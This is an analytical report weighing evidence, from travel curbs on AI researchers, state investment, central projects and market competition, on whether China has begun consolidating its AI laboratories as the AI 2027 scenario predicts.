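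The state has also made it harder for researchers to leave the country. By May 2026, top AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before travelling abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). In September, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported new exit bans for people judged to endanger industrial or technological security. Later that month, *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that some executives' spouses and children now needed approval even for short trips. The restrictions are not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover.

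The travel rules are modest evidence of consolidation, because a government planning to bring researchers together would want to keep them in China. But the rules also serve a simpler purpose, stopping knowledge from reaching the United States, and researchers can still move between Chinese companies, such as from Alibaba to Tencent. An order to join a state laboratory, or a ban on moving between Chinese companies, would be much clearer evidence.

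State ownership is also growing. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes state-backed money as reshaping investment in Chinese technology. Small stakes can bring influence, as in 2021, when a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. But owning shares in several rivals does not necessarily mean the state makes them work together, and DeepSeek's June funding round left its founder in control.

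The central AI projects announced so far have narrower aims than AGI. In December 2025 China launched an AI system that conducts scientific research using the national supercomputing network, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Китай создал госкомпанию в сфере данных для развития ИИ* (2026) reported in October 2026 that China had created National Data Group, a state company that will put data to use, including for AI development. Both could contribute to a unified effort, but neither takes over the leading laboratories.

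Official descriptions do not suggest a merger either. People's Daily's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) calls the industry "locally tailored but nationally coordinated". But it also describes Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong as all seeking comprehensive leadership in AI, which is hard to call a division of labour.

The number of competing companies has been growing. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other parts of the technology industry that have started building their own language models. In May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on its V4-Pro model permanent, and Lin expected rivals to make more cuts in response. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, laboratory leaders said they faced no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly, according to Asia Society's *Reporting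 Back from WAIC 2026*, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would limit which models foreigners could use but would not require Chinese companies to share anything with one another.

There is no public evidence that the nationalisation described in *AI 2027* has begun. The scenario places it in mid-2026, but the date would shift to early 2027 if political events are as far behind the scenario as AI progress was in 2025.

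A small secret project could already exist without affecting any of this evidence. A project that used half of China's computing would be much harder to hide, because the telecoms and cloud companies sell much of their capacity to outside customers, who would notice if several suppliers suddenly withdrew large amounts of it. Some of them reported a shortage in November 2026, but growing demand is enough to explain it.
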